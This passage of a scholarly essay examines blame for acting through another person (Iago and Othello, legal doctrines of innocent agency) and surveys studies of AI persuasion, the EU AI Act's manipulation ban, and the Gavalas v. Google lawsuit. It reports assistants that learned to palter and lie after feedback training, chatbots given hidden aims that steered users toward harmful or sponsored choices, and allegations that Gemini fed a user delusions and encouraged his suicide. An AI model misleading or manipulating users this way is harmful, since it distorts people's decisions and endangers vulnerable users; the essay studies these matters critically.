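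T.M. Scanlon's objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) is more general. He thinks that whether an act is permissible usually depends on the reasons for and against it, not on the agent's intention. The intention matters mainly to what the act means and how much we should blame the agent. On this view, Iago wronged Desdemona because he got an innocent woman killed, and the fact that he used her husband to do it does not further explain the wrong. A gossip who spread the same story, knowing how Othello might react, would also have acted wrongly.

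These objections succeed against the claim that deadly lies are wrong because they use someone. We can explain why it was wrong to get Desdemona killed without appealing to Kant. But Iago also wronged Othello, who killed a woman he loved. Scanlon could say that people have good reason to want their decisions to rest on real facts. But to explain what Othello lost, Scanlon would have to add that Iago replaced the facts to suit his own purposes, which is close to what Kant's defenders mean by using a person.

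The objections also concern whether an act is permissible, not whose act it is. Iago and the gossip both acted impermissibly, but only Iago set out to have Othello kill Desdemona. The lie about Brown is not a counterexample, because it does not make you carry out a plan you would reject. Parfit's own test gives the right result for Iago, since Othello could not rationally have consented to the plan if he had known the facts.

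### Causing a free act

In "Causing Voluntary Actions", Joel Feinberg rejected Hart and Honoré's view that a voluntary act normally cuts off earlier causes. He thought that the more predictable a person's reaction is, the less it breaks the causal connection, whether or not it is voluntary. Iago knew that Othello trusted him and assumed people were as honest as they seemed. On Feinberg's view, Iago could cause the killing without making it any less Othello's choice.

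Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, goes further with a case that involves no deception. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, but Omar thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting with a probability of 0.8 that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar freely does so. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself with the same chance of success. In both cases Stringer directly controls only his own body, his tongue and lips in one and his trigger finger in the other, and the death follows as he intended. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both cases, and that Omar is also fully to blame in the first.

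Blomberg does not claim that Stringer killed Mouzone, and he believes no legal system would hold Stringer liable. This view of the law may be too hasty, because Stringer intended the murder, and after *Jogee* an English court could at least consider whether he had encouraged it.

The argument is convincing about blame, but Omar's position still differs from Othello's. If Omar learned the whole plan just before acting, he would discover that Stringer has his own reasons for wanting Mouzone dead. But Mouzone would still have murdered his beloved, and Omar might well still kill him. If Othello learned the whole plan, he would discover that his wife is faithful and would no longer have a reason to kill her. Iago's plan therefore required Othello not to know the truth, whereas Omar could share Stringer's aim even after learning it. So a person can be fully to blame for another's act without having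 used him as Iago used Othello.

### Iago's crime

*Accomplices*, an encyclopedia entry on American law, treats the play as a case of provocation. If Othello's rage qualifies as a partial excuse, he is guilty of manslaughter, not murder. Iago did not act completely through him, because Othello "still knew what he was doing". Under the old limit on an accessory's guilt, Iago would then be guilty of no more than manslaughter, although he planned the death calmly.

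Kadish's rule about causes offers a solution. Iago deliberately produced Othello's rage, and if the rage made Othello's act less than fully voluntary, Iago can be guilty of murder as a cause of the death, like the instigators in Alldridge's cases of semi-innocent agency. Capps thinks such cases create a deeper problem for the usual view of accessories. If Othello committed only manslaughter and Iago did not himself commit murder, then nobody committed the murder Iago is supposed to be guilty of. Capps concludes that the accessory in such a case must have committed the crime himself.

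All this assumes that Othello killed in a rage. McAdams and Strier (2016) reject that description in their title, *Cold-Blooded and High Minded Murder*, and the last act partly supports them. Othello says Desdemona must die or "she'll betray more men", and he tells her he had thought of the killing as a sacrifice. If he is guilty of murder, the law can simply treat Iago as an accessory. McAdams, in *Vengeance, Complicity and Criminal Law in Othello* (2012), suggests that Iago keeps to an accessory's role to escape liability.

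German courts would usually treat a lie about adultery as giving the direct actor only a motive, which makes the liar an abettor. Othello's talk of sacrifice makes him a little more like the policeman in the Cat King case, but Iago never tells Othello that the ban on killing does not apply to him.

None of these labels determines who deserves more blame. According to America Magazine, the philosopher Christopher Kutz uses the play to argue that an indirect actor can warrant a harsher response than the person who did the harm.

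### Manipulation and selective truth

Iago is also a standard example in the philosophy of manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of manipulation, which differ most over people who say only true things.

On the trickery account, a manipulator tries to make someone think, want or feel something faulty. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator tries to move away from their ideal settings. We should believe what is true and attend to what is relevant. Our desires should fit what we think we have reason to do, and our emotions should fit the facts and draw our attention to what matters.

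This account covers selective truth. Iago reminds Othello that Desdemona "did deceive her father, marrying you", which is true, because she married in secret. *Two Parts of a Single Motive*, an essay on the play's rhetoric, points out that Iago has just repeated a commonplace about Venetian wives deceiving their husbands, and offers this fact as proof that Desdemona is like the rest. Noggle treats such a fact as a red herring because, though true, it has little bearing on whether she is unfaithful now. He also includes deliberate omissions, such as when a charity doesn't mention that most donations pay for salaries and other overheads.

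Noggle says that Iago deceives Othello without lying outright, which is true only at the beginning of the scene. Soon, when Othello is ready to believe him, Iago invents a dream in which Cassio talks to Desdemona, and claims to have seen Cassio wipe his beard with the handkerchief.

In *Conversational Perversions, Implicature and Sham Cancelling in Othello*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne examine how Iago achieves so much before he lies. They build on Paul Grice, who argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating and work out what he means partly from what he chooses to say. When Iago hesitates, or mentions Desdemona's father, Othello assumes he has a reason. Selected truths can therefore mislead even a listener who checks every statement, because he treats the selection itself as evidence, and nothing in the individual statements shows that the selection is unreliable.

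The weakness of the trickery account is that people reasonably disagree about what is relevant, as Noggle admits. A doctor who dwells on the benefits of an operation may think they matter most. Noggle's definition partly solves this problem by requiring an attempt to lead the other person astray, so a doctor who honestly misjudges what matters is not manipulating anyone.

The pressure account describes manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging, sulking or playing on guilt. It fits the adviser who wears the carer down over several weeks, but not the one who calmly tells her only selected truths. The bypassing account describes manipulation as influence that avoids a person's reasoning altogether, as hypnosis or a drug might. It does not cover telling selected truths. Read strictly, it also excludes most of what Iago does, because Othello reasons at length from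 bad evidence. Some writers also count corrupting a person's reasoning as bypassing it, but that makes the account hard to distinguish from trickery.

Michael Klenk argues that a manipulator chooses whatever will influence people and is indifferent to whether it shows them real reasons. This account covers selective truth and does not require the speaker to want anyone to believe something false. But it also covers a salesman who tells customers the plain, relevant truth only because it sells. Its conditions are too weak to settle whose act a killing was. An indifferent adviser may well be blameworthy, but he is more like the pharmacist who misread the label than like Iago, who needed Othello to believe something false.

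### Blaming the workers

These arguments rely on judgements about invented cases, and psychologists have tested how widely people share some of these judgements. Phillips and Shaw (2015), in *Manipulating morality*, asked 78 people in the United States to read about industrial workers who raid a village for food and kill innocent people. The workers' government has caused a severe shortage by destroying farm machinery and food stores, and the workers hear on the government's news channel that the village has a surplus. In one version the government planned all this so that the workers would attack, and in the other it caused the shortage by accident. The workers know nothing of any plan, so their situation is the same in both.

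Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the workers should be blamed. The average was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when the government had planned the attack. Blame for the government rose from 5.05 to 6.27. The news about the food seems to have been true, which would mean that nobody had lied to the workers, yet participants still partly excused them.

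In a second study, with 334 participants, the government always planned an attack, but in one version the workers raided a different village from the one it had in mind. The workers received slightly more blame in that version (4.27 against 3.89), while blame for the government hardly changed. Though small, the difference suggests that people respond to the match between the plan and the act. Phillips and Shaw use this to explain an earlier result by Lagnado and Channon, from a story in which a wife deliberately gives her sick husband an overdose and then calls an ambulance, and the ambulance centre deliberately ignores the call. The wife's intent to kill her husband did not reduce the blame people gave the centre. She had wanted him dead, but she had not intended the centre to ignore her call.

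Phillips and Shaw argue that people see the direct actor as under someone else's control when the act matches that other person's plan. In their last study, 300 people each read one of four stories. Their average agreement that the person behind the act "made" the direct actor do it was 5.27 when that person had intended the act and 3.51 when he had not. They did not think the situation itself put any more pressure on the direct actor in the first case.

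The evidence that this sense of control lowers the blame is weaker. It comes from statistical comparisons of the same people's answers to several questions, and the question about blame often came first. People who had already excused the workers may then have agreed more readily that the government made them attack. Phillips and Shaw tested for this reverse effect in one study and did not find it, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

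### Drugs, nuts and hot coffee

*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments on which features of manipulation lower the direct actor's responsibility. Each experiment had 480 participants and used variations on six stories. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over a table, which sends another man backwards onto his head and kills him. Each experiment varied how much the tourist and the businessman knew and intended. Participants rated both on a seven-point scale that combined causation, free will, blame and moral responsibility.

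The businessman's rating did not differ significantly according to whether a person or a pigeon had dropped the object, whether the tourist had dropped it deliberately, or whether the tourist had foreseen the effect on the businessman. The rating fell slightly, from 4.93 to 4.53, if the tourist wanted to make him jump. In the version closest to *Othello*, the businessman meant to kill Cedric. The businessman's rating was 5.44 if the tourist had wanted only to fluster him and 4.87 if the tourist, too, had wanted Cedric dead.

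A drug that made the businessman want to kill had a far larger effect. It lowered his rating to 3.63, compared with 5.42 when the tourist only dropped a nut, knowing that the businessman would rather kill Cedric than be scalded. In the stories where the direct actor intended the death, only bypassing by another person brought his rating below the scale's midpoint.

The smaller effects should be treated with some caution. The story that scored 4.87 in the sixth experiment was used again in the seventh, where a new group gave the businessman 5.42. That difference is about as large as the effect of the tourist wanting Cedric dead. Murray and Lombrozo also found that the businessman's intentions could lower the tourist's rating, although nothing the businessman did could have caused the tourist to drop the nut. Part of the apparent effect of manipulation may therefore come from having two people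 to hold responsible. Only the effect of bypassing was clearly stronger in one direction.

The experiments did not test a lie like Iago's, because the tourist changed either the businessman's surroundings or his brain, not his beliefs about Cedric. A study by Sripada, which Murray and Lombrozo describe, comes closer. It suggests that people are more lenient towards a manipulated killer partly because the manipulator distorted the information available to the killer.

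### Whether Othello must be less to blame

If blame were a fixed quantity, Iago could count as the killer only to the extent that Othello did not. Phillips and Shaw's results are evidence against this. In their second study, the workers' blame changed but the government's did not, and in later studies, how wrongly people thought the person behind the act had behaved did not explain the reduced blame. When the tourist and the businessman each wanted Cedric dead and no drug was involved, Murray and Lombrozo's participants held both men responsible, rating the tourist 6.11 and the businessman 4.87.

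*Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) gives reasons why people hold someone responsible for carrying out another's decision. Such a person directly causes the outcome and thinks about where, when and how to bring it about. Othello did both, and he also made the decision himself.

Othello's guilt does not depend on the lie. Killing Desdemona would have been murder, or at best manslaughter, even if she had been unfaithful, and he knew enough to see that. Iago also counts as her killer because he hid her innocence from Othello. Othello can therefore be both Iago's tool and his fellow wrongdoer, and he need not be less to blame to count as a tool. Likewise, a carer who acts on an adviser's selected truths may be at fault for not checking the dose with a doctor. But if the adviser left out that her patient had no tolerance to the drug, her carelessness does not show that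 the harm was not his doing.

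## Advisers with a hidden aim and selective truth

Iago mixed a few true remarks with many lies. An adviser who never lies can still greatly influence a person, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

### Four studies out of ten

Suppose that ten equally good studies have examined whether a dose of a painkiller is safe, and five suggest that it is while five suggest that it isn't. The carer starts out thinking both answers equally likely. Each favourable study doubles the odds that the dose is safe, and each unfavourable one halves them. If she reads all ten, the doublings and halvings cancel out, and she still thinks the dose has a 50 percent chance of being safe.

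Now an adviser shows her four of the favourable studies and doesn't mention the other six. The odds double four times, from even to 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94 percent. Her reasoning would be correct if these were the only studies or if someone had picked them at random, but she is mistaken about how they reached her. The adviser can bring her estimate as low as 3 percent by showing her only the five unfavourable studies, or as high as 97 percent by showing her only the five favourable ones.

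A carer who understood the selection would be much harder to persuade. Suppose she knows there were ten studies and that the adviser passes on four favourable ones whenever he has that many. She then learns only that at least four of the ten were favourable. If each study has a two in three chance of being favourable when the dose is safe, and a one in three chance when it isn't, at least four will be favourable 98 percent of the time for a safe dose and 44 percent of the time for an unsafe one. This raises the odds that the dose is safe from even to only about 2.2 to 1, or 69 percent. The adviser has lost most of his influence, but she is still more confident than she would be if she had read all ten studies, because she can't tell that only five were favourable.

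His power therefore came mainly from hiding the selection. In the terms of *Field*, he hid a danger as well as a motive by not telling the carer about the five studies suggesting the dose was unsafe.

Besides choosing which facts to give, an adviser can influence someone by how they present them. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models with a goal distort factual material, draws on earlier research showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers affect how people interpret them. An adviser who handed over all ten studies could still influence the carer by the order in which they presented them.

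### The prosecutor's investigation

Selective truth can do harm even when the reader knows about it, though the case of the suspicious carer might suggest otherwise. In a well-known example from economics, *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor must honestly report the full outcome of his investigation, but he chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness.

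Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 percent. The prosecutor does best by designing an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with a probability of 3/7.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The investigation incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and it clears the other 40. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she knows the chance of guilt is exactly one half. By assumption, she convicts when the chances are even, though the prosecutor could raise the chance above one half by making the investigation very slightly more accurate. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

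Without any investigation, the judge would have wrongly acquitted the 30 guilty people, and with this one she wrongly convicts 30 innocent people instead. She decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100 either way, so the information doesn't help her and only the prosecutor benefits.

The prosecutor cannot raise the conviction rate above 60 percent with any honest report. A rational judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, so her estimates of guilt must average 30 percent. The prosecutor's reports meet this condition by leading her to estimate a 50 percent chance of guilt in 60 cases and zero in the other 40. Her certainty of innocence in those 40 cases doesn't reduce his convictions, since she would have acquitted those defendants anyway. He also depends on the judge having to make a yes-or-no decision, so that a small change in her belief can reverse what she does. The carer,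 who either gives the dose or doesn't, is in the same position.

The judge is probably not the prosecutor's instrument in any legal sense. She is capable, nobody is threatening her, and she knows everything about the investigation, though not the truth it was designed to obscure. Koch thought that even a lying witness influences a court without controlling it, and this prosecutor doesn't lie. But the judge cannot order a better test. The carer who sees four studies is in a worse position, because she doesn't know she needs to ask for more.

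### Misleading answers that nobody asked for

Both examples assume an adviser with a plan, but a language model can learn to mislead without anyone telling it to. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines several kinds of misleading language, including paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead. In its example, an assistant recommends an investment fund for its strong past returns and leaves out the high risks.

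Researchers tested two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that users like. In 1,200 shopping scenarios, the assistant had information about the features of several products, while the customer could see only the prices. After the training, customers' ratings rose sharply. Paltering, the use of selective truths to mislead, rose by 57.8 percent, more than any other kind of misleading language. It also became more harmful. On the study's measure of how well a purchase served the customer, each instance of paltering lowered the score by 0.49 before the training and by 0.89 afterwards. Claims made without evidence had been about as harmful as paltering before the training, and their effect stayed roughly the same afterwards, lowering the score by 0.53.

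The models' internal estimates of whether a product had a feature still followed the facts fairly well, but their statements to customers did not, so the models were not simply confused. They also lied more often: when a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the trained assistant claimed the feature was there 68 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Another language model labelled the answers behind all these figures. The count of palters needs particular caution, because human raters agreed very little with one another about which answers were misleading.

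In a separate test, Liang and colleagues asked larger models to serve a user and an institution with conflicting interests. Every kind of misleading language measured, including paltering, became more common. The models' position in this test was closer to that of a commercial adviser, whose owner may want something that the customer doesn't.

Models that are free to lie may not rely much on selective truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that AI persuaders made false statements in 51 percent of conversations and true but misleading ones in 37 percent. One statistical analysis linked the misleading statements to success, but another linked only flattery to it. Judges also agreed least on which statements were misleading. A rule against false statements would thus remove the more common method and leave the one that is harder to police.

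### Conspiracy theories with and without lies

Measuring how much an adviser loses by sticking to the truth requires comparing the same adviser with and without permission to lie. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, then rated it again after talking to a chatbot that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check found that about nine in ten of the theories were false.

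When OpenAI's GPT-4o could use any argument for the theories, people's belief in them rose by 11.9 points on average. In a later experiment, the researchers told it to persuade people with only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its claims that were plainly false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent, and belief rose by only 4.55 points.

This result partly supports making advisers tell the truth, but some of the reduction came from the chatbot not following its instructions. In about 15 percent of the conversations it did not argue for the theory, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing the other way. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of its original effect. That figure is more relevant to a determined adviser, and it suggests that being honest about each fact reduces his influence by roughly a third.

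In the experiments where the chatbot was free to lie, participants later had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims, and they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. It is less clear how well this would work against an adviser that misleads by selecting truths, because there are no false claims to rebut. Whoever corrects the misleading impression has to know what the adviser left out.

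In the last experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, but the share of people who would post in support of the theory rose by only 8.8 percentage points, and that rise could have been chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and lowered belief in them. Nobody published anything, so the experiment measured what people said they would do. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a changed belief as an act.

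### Harmful choices in imaginary cases

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied choices instead of beliefs. They asked 233 people to consider either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each case had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that didn't exist or one with hidden subscription fees. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

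All three advisers were based on GPT-4o. The neutral one tried to help. The second had a secret target among the harmful options and received 100 points for steering the person to it, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one. The third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

In the emotional cases, people moved to a harmful option 42.3 percent of the time with the second adviser and 12.8 percent with the neutral one. In the purchases, the rate with the second adviser was about 62 percent. The paper reports the neutral adviser's rate there as 35.8 percent in the abstract and 28.3 percent in the results, but the gap is large either way. Adding the list of tactics made almost no difference, apparently because the model could find ways to steer people once it had a choice to steer them toward.

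Most people thought the manipulative advisers were helpful. For purchases, 86.8 percent found the adviser with only a secret target helpful, though 13.2 percent mentioned without being asked that it seemed to have another motive. The adviser also given tactics rarely invented information, doing so in 3.9 percent of its replies about purchases. It much more often flattered or pleased the user, or diverted their attention.

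These results show that a hidden aim can change the choices people state, but not that anyone would have bought the useless tracker. The participants were considering a fictional person's budget and problems, and they lost nothing by choosing badly.

### Books, dice and donations

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue, which they expected to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, and 22.4 percent chose a sponsored book. Others talked to a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 26.8 percent chose one. When the chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books, 61.2 percent chose one.

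Only 22.3 percent of the people in that last group noticed any bias. Telling participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelling those books as sponsored, reduced the earlier figure to 55.5 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The example of the judge would lead one to expect roughly this result, because knowing that someone has an interest in your decision doesn't tell you what he has left out.

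The chatbots seldom made up facts about the books. They praised the sponsored books lavishly, but the techniques most closely linked to success were describing the other books flatly or hedging them with warnings. Selective truth here worked mostly through neglect of those other books. The link is only a correlation, since each chatbot chose its own techniques during the conversation. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbots to hide what they were doing, 40.7 percent of participants still chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6 percent noticed any bias.

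*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) studied an act that was at least slightly wrong, misreporting a die roll for money. A total of 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. One in ten received a payment based on the report, from 50 pence for a one to £3 for a six. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who had received no advice reported 3.98 on average, so some were already cheating.

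Before reporting, most participants read a short piece of advice written either by other people or by GPT-J, an early language model trained on those people's texts. Advice to report a high number raised the average to 4.59 when the model wrote it and to 4.58 when people did. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Knowing that a machine had written the text also made no difference.

The people who wrote the dishonest advice stood to earn a bonus if a reader reported a six, and the rules forbade them to mention it. They had a hidden motive, as Field did when he gave Farquhar whisky, but they hid nothing about the act. Everyone who reported a false number knew that it was false, and participants assigned themselves most of the responsibility when asked to divide it with the adviser. Under the free and informed act rule, they were right to do so. The experiment shows that AI advice can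 encourage people to do wrong, which is different from using them as instruments. GPT-J had nothing to gain from the die, yet its advice worked just as well, so the experiment also separates an adviser's effect from its aim.

### Beliefs and money in the same people

These experiments differ in many ways, so it is hard to compare beliefs measured in one with actions measured in another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured both in the same people. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards on the same subject.

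One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants could take a further step, such as signing a petition or asking to see a financial adviser, and could give up or risk part of their bonus. The charities and funds were fictitious, but participants thought they were real.

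The table gives the results for the model that had only a hidden goal. Each number is the odds of an outcome divided by the odds among people who read the cards, so 1 means no difference. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Investment | Public policy | Food supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides in the direction promoted | 3.05* | 1.83* | 0.79 |
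| Agreed to a further step | 1.16 | 1.25* | 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.38* | 1.25 | 1.02 |

The effects on belief were much larger than those on action. Among people who at first preferred the other investment, 62 percent changed sides after talking to the model, compared with 35 percent of those who read the cards. Of all those who talked to the model, 60 percent then risked their bonus, compared with 52 percent of all the card readers. The bonus went into whatever mix of funds the participant had settled on, so risking it was not quite obedience to the model. The higher rate shows that the conversation made people more confident in their decision.

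The cards were one-sided too, so the study compared selected information in a conversation with selected information on paper. It did not measure how far either would have moved people away from balanced advice. In the discussions of food supplements, where the model did no better than the cards, participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable.

Instructing the model to manipulate people made it do so more often. In the policy discussions, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective in those discussions. Together with the similar result in Sabour and colleagues, this suggests that the hidden aim accounts for most of the effect and the familiar tricks add little. But Akbulut and colleagues counted only eight tactics, and leaving out relevant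 facts was not one of them, so their count would have missed a model that influenced people only through its choice of facts.

### What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits

The European Union regulates such systems regardless of whose act the reader's choice is considered to be. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of its Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but did not propose changing the wording of this ban.

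The ban applies to anyone who places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, so it can cover the developer of a chatbot and a shop that installs one. It covers only systems that use subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The Act doesn't specify whether a selection of true statements can be deceptive. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, refer to false or misleading information. EU consumer law treats factually correct information as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive. An adviser that concealed six studies out of ten could therefore fall under the ban, but the prosecutor's openly designed investigation would be hard to call deceptive.

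The technique must also have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or a group. It must do this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. In the book experiment, about 61 of every 100 people who talked to the promoting chatbot chose a sponsored book, compared with 27 when the chatbot was neutral. The promotion presumably changed the minds of at least 34 of them, but nobody can identify them. That would be a serious problem for a prosecutor who had to prove what caused one person's decision, but it matters less under a rule that also covers the behaviour of groups.

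Finally, the decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can fall on the person who decides, someone else or a group, so harm to an elderly patient counts even if his carer consulted the adviser. This requirement excludes many cases. The promoting chatbot changed many decisions, for example, but a disappointing novel is not significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues take the broader view that manipulation is harmful in itself, whatever the person then does, because it undermines their ability to reason.

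The words "purposefully" and "effect" fit together awkwardly, since it is odd to require a purpose if an effect is enough. The guidelines deal with this by not requiring a human to have planned the manipulation. They recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because such techniques earn approval from the people who rate its answers, much as happened to the shopping assistants in Liang and colleagues. In the guidelines' example, a wellness chatbot that leads some users into dangerous exercise may fall under the ban even though its provider did not intend this. The Act's preamble adds that nobody need have intended to cause significant harm. On this reading, a regulator can often avoid the difficult question of whether the system itself was trying to mislead anyone.

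Catherine Michael was guilty of murder through an innocent agent because she wanted her son dead and nobody who handled the bottle knew what was in it. Article 5(1)(a) requires neither a guilty mind in the company nor innocence in the user. A company can therefore break the rule without intending harm, though it would not be liable under innocent agency. It can also break the rule when the user whose decision its system distorted should, like Othello, have known better.

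The consequences also differ. A company that breaks the rule is penalised for supplying or using a prohibited system, possibly before anyone has been hurt, and is not treated as having given the patient the overdose. The ban also hardly covers the case of a carer who already wants her patient dead and asks a chatbot which dose would be dangerous. A plain, correct answer does not impair her ability to make an informed decision, however serious the harm that follows.

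## Chatbot cases: Gavalas v. Google and the Florida shooting

In the American civil case Gavalas v. Google, a father seeks damages, claiming that Google's chatbot Gemini drew his son into a delusion that ended in the son's death. In Florida, the attorney general is investigating whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is criminally responsible for a mass shooting by a user who allegedly knew exactly what he was planning. Only the Florida investigation is criminal, but the facts alleged in Gavalas look much more like perpetration through another.

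### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Joel Gavalas sued Google in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026. His son Jonathan, 36, had worked with him in the family's debt relief business in Florida. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said in an interview that Jonathan was going through a divorce and had turned to Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*).

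According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), the family says he began using Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary purposes such as help with his writing. They allege that when he started using the voice version, it took on a persona he had not asked for, spoke as if it were influencing events in the real world, and called him its husband and king. The complaint, quoted in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*, alleges that Gemini convinced him that it was a "fully-sentient" superintelligence, that they were deeply in love, and that he was to lead a war to free it.

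The family also alleges that Gemini falsely told Jonathan that federal agents were tracking him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. IBTimes UK reports the allegation that when he sent it a photograph of a car's licence plate, it pretended to look up the number in a database that did not exist and linked the car to the people supposedly watching him.

According to the complaint, Jonathan followed Gemini's instructions on 29 September and went to a storage area near Miami International Airport, carrying knives and expecting to intercept a truck with a humanoid robot on board. Gemini had allegedly told him to leave no witnesses. No truck came, and he attempted other missions over the next few days. Gemini then allegedly told him that his body had served its purpose and that he could leave it behind to join his "AI wife". When he expressed doubts about ending his life and worried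 about his family, Gemini allegedly told him to leave them letters and videos. He died on 2 October.

In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google offered its sympathies and said it was reviewing the claims. It said Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, and that Gemini had made clear it was AI and had referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times. It added that AI models are not perfect. Edelson replied that this was what a company might say about a bad recipe.

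The reminders that Gemini was an AI are a weak answer to these allegations, because Jonathan already believed that he was talking to one. His alleged mistake was to think that it was conscious and loved him. The hotline referrals matter more, because they pointed him to people who could help and are evidence that Google had tried to prevent such a death. How much they helped depends on when they appeared and what Gemini wrote next. A man who thinks federal agents are following him may not trust a hotline.

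### Was the decision free?

If the allegations are true, Jonathan's decision would fail most of the German test. It rested on false beliefs about matters that were important to him, and his doubts suggest that he had no settled wish to die. Whether he could still weigh the reasons for and against dying is a medical question. The family accuses Google of not equipping Gemini to recognise psychosis, but no court has found that Jonathan was psychotic.

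Jonathan's case clearly resembles *Sirius*, but the woman in *Sirius* did not think she was going to die. By his family's account, Jonathan had doubts about ending his life. He probably knew that his body would die but was wrong about what would happen to him afterwards. On Erkens's view of beliefs in an afterlife, he was therefore not deceived about his death.

However, the story Jonathan allegedly heard was not religious. According to O'Brien, a suicide note that Gemini drafted described his death as uploading his consciousness to a "pocket universe". A court can find that no such upload was possible without deciding whether anyone's religion is true. This makes it easier to treat Jonathan as deceived about the act itself, and the BGH's 2023 test would in any case cover a mistake this important.

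The BGH also requires that the perpetrator steer the victim. According to the complaint, the chatbot gave Jonathan instructions for four days, each building on the last, and encouraged him to go on when he hesitated. This resembles the pressure in the telephone case. A person who sent these messages, knowing they were false and wanting Jonathan dead, would very probably be guilty in Germany of killing him through his own act.

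The airport mission raises a similar question about harm to others. If a truck had arrived and Jonathan had attacked the driver, his position would have been much like that of the policeman in the Cat King case. A human who made up the story could have been a perpetrator through him, even if Jonathan was also guilty.

### A deception without a deceiver

All of this assumes that somebody knew the story was false and wanted Jonathan to act on it. The couple in the Cat King case had invented the Cat King, and the man in *Sirius* wanted the insurance money. Nothing in the reported allegations suggests that anyone at Google wrote the messages, followed the conversation or wanted Jonathan dead.

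Under current law, the program itself cannot be the guilty party. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that the law treats an AI system as software or property, with no legal personality and no capacity for a guilty mind. It is also doubtful that Gemini in fact had any aim. A chatbot can produce a story about wanting to be free because the conversation has been heading that way. Similarly, the shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues studied misled customers although nobody had told them to.

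Google's employees might have known about the danger. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, a volunteer summary and not a strong source, says the complaint alleges that Jonathan's account triggered 38 flags for sensitive queries and that no one intervened. Edelson told the Associated Press it was unclear whether Jonathan's most alarming conversations had ever reached a human reviewer. A reviewer who read them and did nothing would have known about the danger without intending a death. That could be serious negligence, but it would not be using Jonathan to kill himself.

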